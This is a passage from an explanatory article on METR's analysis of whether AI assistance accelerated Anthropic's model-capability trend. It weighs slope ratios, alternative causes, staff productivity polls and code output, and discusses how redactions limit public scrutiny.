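The 1.9 figure is higher than the 1.7 figure in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training three of those models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

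Other reasonable choices gave different ratios. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the values for Anthropic's earlier models might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the models just before October 2025 were underrated, the earlier slope would be too low and the later one too high.

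METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR's central figures fall short of Anthropic's yardstick, which is a doubling attributable to AI. At an 80% share, a doubling would require a total speed-up of 2.25 times, which is well within METR's range. The policy's own wording, a dramatic acceleration probably related to automation, is easier to satisfy. In a post that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

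### What else could make the slope steeper

AI assistance could make AECI rise faster, but more compute, more researchers, a new training method or a larger kind of model could produce the same slope.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That removes one of the main alternative explanations, but not the others. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

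nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In Epoch AI's public data, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, and few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because coding agents were still weak. This is a serious objection, since the same change in training could explain both bends. It predicts that Anthropic's slope will stay roughly constant from now on, whereas growing help from AI should make it steeper still. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further, but there are too few models to settle the question.

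The trend may also include a one-off jump, because Mythos Preview was much better than the models before it. Suppose capability always rises by 15 points a year, except for one 6-point jump. Over the six months that include the jump, the gain is 13.5 points instead of 7.5, which looks like a 1.8-fold speed-up. Over a full year it looks like 1.4-fold, and over two years 1.2-fold. Because the apparent speed-up shrinks over longer periods, there is good reason to require a sustained acceleration.

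dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with such a jump and still found a steeper slope afterwards, so a jump alone doesn't seem to explain the data. The refits give the recent trend as about 29 AECI points a year. Dividing by METR's ratio of 1.9 implies about 15 before October 2025. (Comparing the 29 with Epoch AI's 14 points a year would be a mistake, because the units may differ.)

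| Estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, three break dates | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

Hiring is another possible cause. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

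### Evidence from staff and code

Evidence about the cause has to come from inside the company, and most of it is hard to interpret. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. Under the power law above, a twelvefold gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.6, close to the 1.7 implied by METR's guess, but both figures are too uncertain for the agreement to be strong evidence.

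Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if a line of code is still worth as much as before. That assumption is doubtful because AI models may write longer code for the same task. Others at METR also disagree with the conclusion. Even if it is right, doubling researchers' output would raise the pace of progress by only about 14%, assuming that pace scales with output to the power of 0.19.

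METR's interviews are more direct evidence that AI played a role. Staff said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. This is compatible with Anthropic's earlier finding that its models could not replace senior researchers, since AI could make a company's work much faster long before it could replace them.

### How much the public has to take on trust

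Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question.

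METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. This independence makes METR's account more credible than Anthropic's own. The published chart allowed dprkay to test different trend lines, but nobody outside the two organisations can run a similar test on the 80% attributed to AI.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where it stands relative to its policy.
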